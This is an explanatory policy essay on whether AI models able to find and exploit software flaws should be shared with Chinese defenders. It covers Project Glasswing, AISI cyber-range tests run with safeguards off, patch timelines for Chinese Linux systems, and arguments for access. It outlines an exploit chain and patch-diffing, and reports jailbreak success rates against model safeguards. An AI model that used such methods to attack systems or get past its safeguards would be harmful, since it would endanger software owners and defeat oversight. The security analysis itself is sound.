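# Should advanced AI hacking abilities be shared with China? Access, export controls and the security of critical software

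## What would sharing mean, and how did the question arise?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown security flaws in major software and write working attacks on them, largely unaided. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on sale, so that they could repair their software before others had a comparable tool. None of the partners it named was Chinese, and when a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access that month, the company refused. By the end of the year a second American company, OpenAI, had models that could break into well-defended test networks, and Chinese officials in private talks were expressing unease about what such models might do to their country.

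Whether the refusal was wise depends partly on what sharing means. A company can hand over the model itself, let others use it over the internet, or pass on only a corrected piece of code. The way software flaws work determines what each of these would give a Chinese recipient.

### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account by Anthropic's researchers, describes a fairly simple one in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system for servers. The part of FreeBSD that lets computers share files over a network copies a piece of each incoming login request into a 96-byte stretch of memory. The programmers' length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so a stranger's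 request could run 304 bytes past the end of that space and overwrite what the computer keeps there, including the record of which instruction to carry out next.

The mistake was 17 years old. Until FreeBSD's developers learned of it, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the software's maker doesn't know about it. An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Mythos Preview wrote one that sends six requests in a row. The first five lay out data in the server's memory, and the sixth sets off a chain of instructions that adds the attacker's key to the keys the server accepts for its administrator account. The attacker can then log in from anywhere on the internet with complete control. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here a stricter length check would be enough, but it would protect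 only the servers whose owners installed it.

Anthropic's researchers wanted the flaw repaired, but they also asked the model for the exploit because the people who maintain software need to know which reports are urgent. From the source code alone, the team might have set this one aside, since FreeBSD has a protection that normally stops overflows of this kind. Only the attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the protection did not cover this piece of code. Defenders therefore do much of an attacker's work when they check whether a flaw matters.

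Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Developers can restrict what users may ask of such a model, but nobody has built one that can patch vulnerabilities without also being able to exploit them.

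Even a patch can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can find the flaw and attack machines that have not yet been updated. Carlini and colleagues tested this with a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked out 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Attackers have always tried to exploit flaws before owners install the patch, and a model like this lets them do it faster.

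### From April to December 2026

The best-known finding of April was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that many firewalls use. The flaw allowed anyone to crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, though the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into an attack. In Linux, Mythos Preview combined up to four flaws at a time to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, but after several thousand scans it had not produced a working remote attack on the Linux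 kernel.

A comparison on the browser Firefox best shows how large a step this was. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one the next morning.

Outsiders could check only a little of this. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints that would later prove what it had known. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. By 22 May, the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total found by the company and its partners at more than ten thousand serious flaws, and said that people could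 no longer verify, report and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the related point that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

The strongest evidence since then comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its April test was a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest of them.

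Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no weak path for the models to discover. The models were told only to obtain the scrambled password of the research department's administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

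*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that guards stored passwords because it did not work well inside the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. A bank with a competent security team on duty would be a harder target than Zero Energy, but nobody has measured how much harder.

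AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, meaning without the training, filters and monitoring that are meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary OpenAI customer can do. They are highly relevant to sharing, however, because they indicate the capabilities available to someone who held the model outright or could use it without restriction.

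AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra still has limits. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested it on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy tasks, 39% on hard ones and zero in the top category. But more than one company now has the ability, so a refusal by Anthropic alone no longer determines who gets it.

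### Who received access, and who asked

Project Glasswing began with Anthropic and eleven named partners: the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members use the model over the internet, through Anthropic's own service or the large cloud providers, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition in June of about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet set conditions. The US government also helped decide who got access that month. On 26 June, two weeks after a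 US export order on the newer Mythos 5, it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

Anthropic gave two reasons for the programme, with conflicting implications for Chinese organisations. The first was the importance of the software. Anthropic said it was working with the organisations behind infrastructure that billions of people depend on, and by that measure a large Chinese bank or the operator of China's power grid would have a good claim to join. The second was national security. In the same launch announcement, Anthropic named China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia, as a source of state-sponsored attacks, and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic published no rule on nationality, but admitting a Chinese member would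 have fitted poorly with that aim.

The request came later in April, at a closed "Track 2" meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign policy institute. Track 2 meetings are unofficial conversations that governments use to explore subjects before formal talks. The New York Times reported on the meeting in May, and Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays the main points. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's people for access to Mythos, and they refused. The exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council.

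US officials also told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This is one side's inference, and Telecomlive cites no document or witness to support it. It is plausible, since Chinese participants in such dialogues often have ties to the state and seldom raise a sensitive matter without some idea of how officials at home will react. But the representative may have been exploring the idea alone, in which case the request was a question from a researcher rather than an approach by a government. The account also doesn't specify which Chinese organisations would have used the model, or on what terms. Anthropic refused access to Mythos, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody asked whether it would scan a Chinese bank's software or pass on a patch.

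The matter soon reached the two governments. AI was at the forefront of the agenda for the first time before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* linked the pressure for talks to Mythos and noted China's exclusion from early access. In August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing feared the model as a potential offensive weapon. The Next Web recounted that they also resented Anthropic for denying China its systems even for ordinary use. This second complaint is broader than the Singapore request because it concerns everyday commercial service, which could be granted without giving anyone in China a tool for finding zero-days.

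### What a company could share

The forms of sharing run from the model itself down to a general warning.

| Form of sharing | What the recipient learns | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Everything the model can do | Run it in secret, remove its safeguards, retrain it, copy it to others |
| Unrestricted remote access | Flaws and exploits for any software it chooses | Repair or attack at will, until the developer cuts the connection |
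| Remote access with safeguards | Flaws and fixes, and exploits only where the safeguards fail or permit them | Repair its own software; attack with more effort and more risk of detection |
| Scans run by the developer | The flaws in the software it submits | Repair that software, and attack others who use the same code |
| Lists of flaws | Where the mistakes are in software the developer has examined | Write patches, or write exploits before patches exist |
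| Finished patches | The corrected code and, by comparison, the old mistake | Protect its own systems; attack those who have not updated |
| Warnings | That a danger exists and roughly where | Update faster, watch more closely |

Unlike remote access, which a developer can end by closing the account, sharing a model's weights cannot be undone. How much the weights would add to what China already has depends on how capable its own models are. The Decoder reported that in mid-2026 the best freely downloadable Chinese models trailed the leading closed models by four to five months on AISI's tasks. AISI cautioned that the gap does not predict how soon the Chinese models will match Mythos Preview.

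With remote access, the developer keeps the model's weights and can see what users ask. A Chinese bank that sent its code to an American company for inspection would therefore reveal its weaknesses to that company, and perhaps to the American government. The developer would have to worry about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. A recipient could use an account meant for repairing software to collect those answers.

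Safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. Roughly one attempt in twelve still succeeds, and an attacker can try again. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. But stricter refusals make the model less useful to defenders, who need exploits to judge which flaws are urgent, as the FreeBSD case showed. For that reason, Anthropic has since October 2026 let security professionals who pass its checks apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. "Access with safeguards" can describe very different products, so anyone arguing for Chinese access has to specify which one they mean.

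In a scan run by the developer, the recipient submits software and gets back a report without ever handling the model. One proposal for China, the supervised scan, builds on this arrangement. Developer-run scans are safest for code that only the recipient uses. If the software contains Linux or another common component, the report also gives the recipient information about other systems that use that component.

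Lists of flaws raise the same difficulty more sharply. Security researchers normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker privately and publish only after a fix exists or a deadline passes. Anthropic set a deadline of 90 days, which can be extended by 45. Someone outside that channel who received the list early would have a stock of zero-days, or flaws with no fix yet, and could do more damage with them in a week than with a well-guarded account. The table is ordered by how much ability changes hands, which does not always match the immediate danger.

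Patches for open-source software are already available to everyone. Once a fix for the FreeBSD flaw is public, an administrator in Shanghai can install it on the same day as one in Chicago. Warnings are just as freely available. When AISI published its December results, Britain's NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The notice is addressed to organisations of every kind, and anyone in China can read it.

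### Who the recipient would be

Sharing with "China" could mean sharing with recipients that have quite different needs. The state and the army have networks to defend, and they also run the hacking operations that worry American officials. They could use a tool that finds software flaws for both purposes, and outsiders would have little way of telling how it was being used.

State-owned operators run the power grid, the telephone networks and the largest banks. They depend on software that others write, so they most need patches and the staff to install them. Scans would help with systems built for their own use.

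Private technology companies write and maintain a great deal of software, so they could make fuller use of remote access than a grid operator could. Several also develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so distillation is a more serious concern with them than with a bank.

Open-source maintainers look after projects whose code companies and countries use in their own versions. A maintainer in China may be responsible for code that American firms run, and a fix to that code protects users in both countries. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and opened a separate route for maintainers to apply for access. Maintainers' fixes reach China without any decision to share with China, as long as Chinese users install them. The fixes don't help software that Chinese organisations wrote for themselves, or changed so much that the original project's patches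 no longer fit.

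## How exposed is Chinese critical software if its defenders are left out?

Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as their Western counterparts, so they get many of Project Glasswing's fixes without being members. A fix protects them only after someone has adapted it to the Chinese version of the software and each owner has installed it. They don't get fixes from the project for software that no Glasswing member examines.

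### What Chinese institutions run

China's servers run a mix of open-source code, foreign commercial products and domestic replacements, many of which are versions of Linux. A common base for these replacements is openEuler, which Huawei open-sourced in 2019 and the Chinese foundation OpenAtom now hosts. openEuler was expected to pass 16 million deployments by the end of 2025, with users in telecoms, finance and utilities, according to the project's *Empowering AI Acceleration* (2025). Its partner list shows that Kylin, UnionTech, Kylinsec and China Telecom's cloud business sell systems built on it.

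When others use a project's code to make their own version, programmers call the original project "upstream". Linux is upstream of openEuler, and openEuler is upstream of Kylinsec's product. A Linux fix may therefore pass through two other organisations before it reaches a power company.

Kylinsec's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), puts server operating system installations in China at about 5.13 million in 2024, with openEuler and similar Linux systems holding 25.7% of the market. Finance accounted for 21.5% of demand, government for 17.6% and internet companies for 16.7%. The 25.7% share comes to about 1.3 million installations, far below openEuler's own count, which includes every deployment since its launch. The lower figure may cover only a single year, and neither figure measures how many machines are running today.

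Figures for grids and hospitals are harder to find. Kylinsec says that its system is a leading domestic choice in the power industry and that operators use it to dispatch electricity and control power stations, but the company is describing its own product. The best-known system for ministries is Kylin. KylinOS V11 uses version 6.6 of the Linux kernel and serves government, finance and telecoms, according to TechNode's *China releases Linux-based KylinOS V11 to strengthen the nation's OS ecosystem* (2025).

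Foreign products are still widely used in China. Kylinsec cites a forecast that the domestic share of server operating systems will rise from 35% to 65% within three years, so other systems hold about two thirds of the market at the start. Windows and macOS remain common on office computers. The consultancy Envisioning, in *Domestic Operating System Ecosystem (OpenKylin/deepin)*, describes a government mandate to replace Windows throughout the state sector.

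Some domestic systems are built on old software. Kylin's edition for financial trading uses a line of the Linux kernel that dates from 2018. According to Kylin Software's release notes, *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统 V10 SP3 交易增强版发布说明* (2025), one small kernel update repaired more than 300 registered flaws, so a broker who postponed it left all of them unrepaired.

### One fix on its way to a Chinese server

A Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail dates from 2017, when a change meant to speed up the kernel's encryption code let it use the same memory for input and output. As a result, anyone with an ordinary account could alter, four bytes at a time, the computer's working copy of a file they were only allowed to read. *Urgent Security Update* (2026), from the makers of the Chinese desktop system deepin, explains that an attacker could take full control of the machine by altering the program that lets people switch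 to the administrator account.

The kernel's developers repaired the flaw on 1 April 2026, mainly by undoing the 2017 change. Their fix did not fit the older kernels in many Chinese systems. In *[PATCH openEuler-1.0-LTS] crypto*, a message to openEuler's kernel mailing list, the Huawei engineer Yi Yang submitted a version for one of these kernels after resolving conflicts with the old code in four files. For a fuller repair, openEuler's developers assembled ten patches and went through at least four versions of the set. The project published its advisory, *OESA-2026-2174* (2026), on 3 May, 32 days after the upstream fix.

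For most of that month, few people had reason to hurry. The flaw's public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), is dated 22 April and lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10. A week later, openEuler (2026) issued a list of repairs for one of its versions, in which a dozen entries had higher scores. The alarm came on 29 April. James (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, recorded that a working attack script was already circulating and that Linux maintainers were comparing affected versions. openEuler issued its advisory on the flaw within four days.

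Other Chinese suppliers moved at a similar pace. By 30 April deepin had sent the fix to users of one of its two kernels, but users of the other had to wait for the next system update. Huawei began investigating its products on 1 May and finished by 6 May, according to its *Statement on Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431) "Copy Fail" on Linux Kernel* (2026). HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, warned its users in *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* that complete attack code was publicly available.

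Neither Chinese maintainers nor Western distributors of Linux had early notice of the Linux flaw Copy Fail. The distributors have a private mailing list for such warnings, but Techzine reported that nobody had used it to warn them about it. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman pointed out that the kernel's security team has worked largely without the list since about 2005.

When people do use the linux-distros list, Chinese systems are left out. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 members, including a Russian distribution but no Chinese one. openEuler applied in October 2023. In *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, Aron Xu (2023) told the list that the project usually fixed serious flaws within 7 days and medium ones within 14. The moderator, Solar Designer (2023), advised against admission for the time being in the same discussion, because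 legal worries might stop other people from using the list. One objector, Igor Seletskiy (2023) of CloudLinux, feared that Chinese reporting rules would require a member to pass flaws to the government. Chinese defenders were therefore excluded from an important channel more than two years before Glasswing existed.

There is less public evidence about installation, the last step. *麒麟操作系统安全漏洞治理案例集* (2025), a casebook by Kylin Software and nine security companies, sets ambitious targets of 48 hours to write a patch for a serious flaw and 72 hours for the customer to install it. But in one of its cases, a scan in June 2025 still found a serious 2023 flaw in OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely. The casebook places this case in government, finance, energy, telecoms and defence. For hospital imaging systems, it recommends isolating the machines first and repairing them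 later, so that a shutdown doesn't interrupt diagnosis. The cases are anonymous, and companies that sell security products chose them, so they show that long delays happen but not how common they are.

### Counting the days

An attacker can start work as soon as a fix is public. The Copy Fail patch included the affected lines, a reference to the 2017 change it reversed and a note that input and output came from different areas of memory, but no mention of a security risk. A busy maintainer could have mistaken it for routine cleanup, while an attacker who wondered why developers had reversed a nine-year-old change had a good lead. Anthropic's Linux tests suggested that AI makes it cheap to examine every change this way.

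Defenders are slower. Fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions of Linux people use, and some take more than half a year because maintainers overlook them, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce kernel flaws from published patches.

Early notice of a flaw can shorten the time that Chinese systems are exposed to attack. As an illustration, suppose that the maintainers of a Chinese system need 30 days to merge an upstream fix, that a bank then needs 60 days to install it, and that an attacker needs one day to build an exploit from the public patch. The attacker is ready one day after the patch is published and the bank is safe after 90 days, so the bank is exposed for 89 days. If the maintainers and the bank can start 45 days before publication, the exposure falls to 44 days.

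| Illustrative case | Calculation | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No early notice | 30 + 60 − 1 | 89 |
| 14 days' notice | 30 + 60 − 1 − 14 | 75 |
| 45 days' notice, used for merging only | 60 − 1 | 59 |
| 45 days' notice, used for merging and installing | 30 + 60 − 1 − 45 | 44 |
| No early notice, but installation in 3 days | 30 + 3 − 1 | 32 |

The 44-day figure is optimistic. The Linux distributors' list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, and members may not deliver the fix to customers during that time because an update can reveal the flaw. Under such a rule, even 45 days of secrecy would help only with merging the fix, and the exposure would be 59 days.

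A bank that met the casebook's 72-hour target without any early notice would do better than one that had 45 days' warning and took two months to install the fix. *Aftershock* (2026) traced kernel fixes from Linux into Google's common Android kernel and then to its Pixel phones, and it also found that most of the delay came at the later stage, between the common kernel and the phones. Chinese servers may differ. The Copy Fail fix took a month just to reach openEuler, and a bank using a commercial version of it might have waited longer.

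### Does exclusion from Glasswing lengthen the exposure?

In a translation published in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, China-based analysts at the research firm IDC observe that Chinese finance, energy, government services and health care extensively use open-source software and general-purpose operating systems, in which Mythos has found many serious flaws. Glasswing's members can learn about those flaws and get fixes quickly. The analysts argue that Chinese vendors get neither the information nor the guidance on repairs, so they have to find and patch the flaws themselves, at greater cost and with longer exposure.

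This argument is weak for open-source code that maintainers patch in public, because Chinese engineers can use the published fixes too. Members may still gain some time by protecting their own systems before publication. But most of a Chinese bank's delay comes from adapting and installing the fix, which access to Mythos would not directly shorten. A model might speed up the adapting, though less advanced models can help with that too.

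Some public security fixes never reach the software that needs them. *Patch2QL* (2024) examined the kernels of several Linux distributions and found that openEuler consistently merged security patches for its base kernel version. But maintainers often missed fixes for features they had borrowed from later versions, because they believed their older kernel was unaffected. The study found these gaps using search rules generated automatically from existing patches, a method that doesn't require a model with hacking abilities like Mythos Preview's.

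Foreign commercial software is a middle case. Microsoft, Apple and Cisco can examine their own products with Mythos, and a Chinese ministry that still receives Windows updates gets the resulting fixes. If the ministry switches to a domestic system based on Linux, it loses Microsoft's fixes but gains the public ones for Linux. China's push for technological independence therefore increases its reliance on software that only Chinese defenders are likely to check.

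IDC's argument is strongest for that software. Glasswing members scan their own systems and open-source code, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity*. They have little reason to examine a Chinese company's private additions. For example, a flaw in Kylin's update program, published in March 2023, let attackers inject their own commands. According to the Kylin casebook, an internet company still had the faulty version on its servers a year later. Customers with flawed drivers for China's Phytium processors have to ask Kylin or the hardware maker for a special patch. If the manufacturer misses such a flaw, no upstream project will repair it.

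Some Chinese security specialists also worry about the open-source parts of domestic systems. These systems share so much code that a foreign government with a Mythos-class model could search it for flaws, keep them secret and use them against power grids or banks in a crisis. Public patches do not protect against flaws that the finder never reports. Chinese membership of Glasswing would help only if the defenders' scans found the same flaws, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows which flaws they may be keeping secret.

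A security researcher using the name Wen'an, whom ChinaTalk also quotes, does not share IDC's view of Glasswing. Wen'an thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first, and said the published flaws did not yet threaten people's mobile payment accounts. Chinese maintainers also have some AI tools of their own. openEuler's late April update includes a fix to a driver in which AI tools had found faults.

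In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the American security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie write that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as Linux, major browsers and popular open-source projects. Industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software are less familiar, so Mythos is probably worse at finding or exploiting flaws in them. A program written for one Chinese grid operator may be safer from a casual attacker for that reason.

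It would also be harder for the operator to check. Schneier and Lie warn that an attacker who knows the field could supply what the model lacks and find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. The people who built Chinese grid software are the defenders best placed to do the same for it, but they have no access to the model. Schneier and Lie want broader access for academic researchers and specialists in such fields, but they don't call for Chinese access. One reader of the essay objected that industrial and medical software is typically so insecure that attackers hardly need Mythos. If that's right, many Chinese operators could start with weaker tools they already have.

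### Chinese-made equipment abroad

Other countries also depend on Chinese products and code. Their companies and households use Chinese-made routers, electric vehicles and drones, and Chinese programmers contribute to software used everywhere. Fortress Information Security's *Cyber Threat Alert* (2024) reported that 90% of the software products it studied in American critical infrastructure contained code from developers in China. Fortress sells protection against this kind of risk, and its figure counts any Chinese contribution, however small or harmless. The figure still shows how hard it would be to separate American and Chinese software.

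Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argues in *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* that Mythos-class models should make foreign buyers less afraid of Chinese equipment. Eoyang addresses two common fears: that Beijing could have a manufacturer build in a secret way to spy on a product or disable it, and that the manufacturer's knowledge of the design would make such a back door easy to add later. Once any buyer can search a product with a Mythos-class model, Eoyang argues, a hidden back door is much more likely to be found, and the manufacturer no longer knows much more about the product than the buyer does. A company caught refusing to close a back door would lose its customers' trust.

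On this view, the United States should judge Chinese products one by one instead of banning whole categories because of where they come from. A data centre operator could test a Chinese battery controller against an American one. Eoyang also expects that Chinese manufacturers will need a more open process for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them if they want to keep selling abroad. China's present rules hinder this by requiring such reports to go to the government first.

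ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, inserted two objections into the article. A model from 2027 might create a back door that a model from 2026 can't find, and a buyer who keeps installing the manufacturer's updates is running new code each time, so testing a router on the day of purchase reveals little about what it will run a year later. Schneider also points out that import bans have purposes other than security, such as keeping enough industry at home to expand production in a crisis, and better testing would not remove that reason for a ban.

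Eoyang's proposal gives the models to buyers and does not require Chinese access. But a European company that finds a flaw in a Chinese-made router can only disconnect the device or report the flaw, and then usually has to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch. Foreign customers therefore have an interest in how well Chinese manufacturers can repair software, apart from any economic damage that might spread from an attack inside China.

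## What are the arguments for giving Chinese defenders access?

Other countries depend on Chinese factories for medicines and industrial parts, so an attack inside China could hurt people elsewhere without touching any Chinese-made device. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to care about Chinese defences. Other arguments are based on the number of people looking for flaws, the criminals who threaten both countries, the harm that restrictions do to defenders everywhere, and the unfairness of letting one company choose whom to protect. Few of the people who make these arguments call for Chinese access themselves, so using their arguments to support it requires extra premises.

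### Damage that spreads

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, S. Alex Yang, who teaches operations management at London Business School, and Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote about the economic danger of Mythos. They call it naive to think that the United States can protect itself by securing only its own firms. A cyberattack that paralysed China's energy system and shut down much of its manufacturing would, they argue, resemble the COVID-19 lockdowns, which closed Chinese factories for weeks. Other countries would soon run short of medicines and industrial supplies, and prices would soar. They compare this to the war in Iran, where a much weaker country disrupted the world economy by controlling a single strait.

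Malicious code can also cross borders directly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a self-spreading program that reached more than 200,000 computer systems around the world in 2017. It accidentally disrupted hospitals across England until a researcher found a way to switch it off.

An argument for Chinese access needs three premises: that a large attack on China would seriously harm the United States, that access would make such an attack much less likely to succeed, and that access would prevent more harm than it caused. Yang and Zhang make a good case for the first, but their account of how slowly companies update software counts against the second. They point out that updating old business software after someone finds a flaw can take months or years, because companies set budgets by the quarter or the year and security teams have limited capacity.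 In the 2017 attack, for example, many victims had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published two months earlier.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose that a shutdown of Chinese factories would cost the American economy $50 billion, and that access would lower the annual chance of a shutdown from 2% to 1.5%. The United States would save an average of $250 million a year. If the same access also raised the annual chance of an equally costly attack on the United States by half a percentage point, that would cancel the saving. These figures are invented, and Yang and Zhang offer no real ones.

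They themselves conclude that the two governments should negotiate. Each can do the other great economic harm, so each has a reason to agree on limits. But an agreement between governments would not stop criminal gangs, and China would still need better defences against them. The argument therefore supports some help as well as diplomacy, mainly for sectors whose failure would harm other countries, such as electricity and medicines. It gives Americans little reason to worry about software used only within China, such as a tax office's.

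### More people looking for flaws

Chinese researchers have found serious flaws in Western software for years. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many business programs use to record their activity. It was later nicknamed Log4Shell and scored 10 out of 10 for severity. *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024) covers the Chinese teams at Pwn2Own, an international contest that pays researchers for breaking into popular products and reports the flaws they find to the makers. Keen Team took part in 2014 and a Tencent team in 2016, but Chinese teams stopped attending in 2018 under pressure from Beijing.

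Chinese researchers have continued to report flaws by other routes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites a study that found they still help disclose flaws despite China's rules on reporting them to the government. Ding gives no count, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier reporting continues.

If people this skilled had Mythos, they might find flaws that Glasswing's members miss, and repairs to shared code would protect Americans too. How many flaws they would add depends on how much the searches overlap. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and Glasswing's members find 60. A Chinese team that could find 30 of the 100 would add 12 if its search were independent, since 30% of the remaining 40 is 12. Two teams using the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, so the team would add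 fewer than 12. A team using a different model might add more. Yang and Zhang expect that inferior models from rival countries will still find some flaws that Mythos misses, which is a reason to welcome reports from Chinese researchers who use Chinese models.

The more serious difficulty is that defenders are no longer short of flaws to fix. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners were already finding flaws faster than people could verify and patch them, so twelve more reports would only add to the backlog. More engineers writing and testing patches would help, but Chinese engineers can already do that for open-source projects.

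The argument is strongest for the domestic Chinese software that Glasswing's members have little reason to examine. Fixing flaws in that software would mostly protect Chinese users and foreign buyers of Chinese equipment. Even then, whoever found a flaw would have to tell the software's maker before anyone else exploited it.

### Criminals who threaten both countries

Alvin Wang Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who spent 35 years in the technology business, much of it in China, worries more about hackers and terrorists than about the two governments. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he told James Lindsay that governments refrain from shutting down each other's power grids because they know the conflict would escalate. Criminals and terrorists don't have that fear, and they do the most damage on the first day an exploit is available.

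Chinese specialists expect more attackers of this kind. The researcher Wen'an said in the interview ChinaTalk translated that a serious attack used to take skilled people months, but that someone with no training might soon manage it by sending an AI a couple of voice messages. IDC's analysts expect criminal attacks on China to become stealthier and more efficient.

A related argument is that some Chinese defence does not harm the United States. For example, no American is worse off if a hospital in Wuhan withstands a ransomware attack.

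But fixing a flaw keeps out every intruder who relied on it, and some of them may work for American intelligence. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, favours talks with China on AI, partly because they help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chu was speaking about Chinese AI in general, not about bank software, but an official who thinks this way could easily see a well-patched Chinese ministry as a loss for the United States.

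There may also be a less direct risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety technology to seat belts and brakes, which can encourage a driver to go faster. American policymakers similarly feared that giving Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons would lead it to keep its weapons closer to readiness, because it would have more control over them. By analogy, the Chinese government might take more risks in attacking others' networks if it trusted its own to survive retaliation. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* warns the United States against letting China extend its edge in cyberspace.

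These drawbacks are real for ministries and military suppliers, but much smaller for hospitals. They also depend on the kind of help given. Graylin wants the two countries to tell each other about security flaws they find in each other's banks and power grids, so that both can fix them before criminals exploit them. This would mean sharing findings without sharing the model. Graylin also wants hotlines, so that neither government mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other.

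### Restrictions that hurt defenders everywhere

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has criticized Project Glasswing for reasons that have little to do with China. It argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same AI system, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code continuously and fix each vulnerability permanently. Under restricted access, a bank that isn't on the list can't use the model, while attackers look for substitutes.

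R Street thinks those substitutes already exist. The security start-up Aisle tested eight cheap open-weight models on the code containing the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight detected it. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

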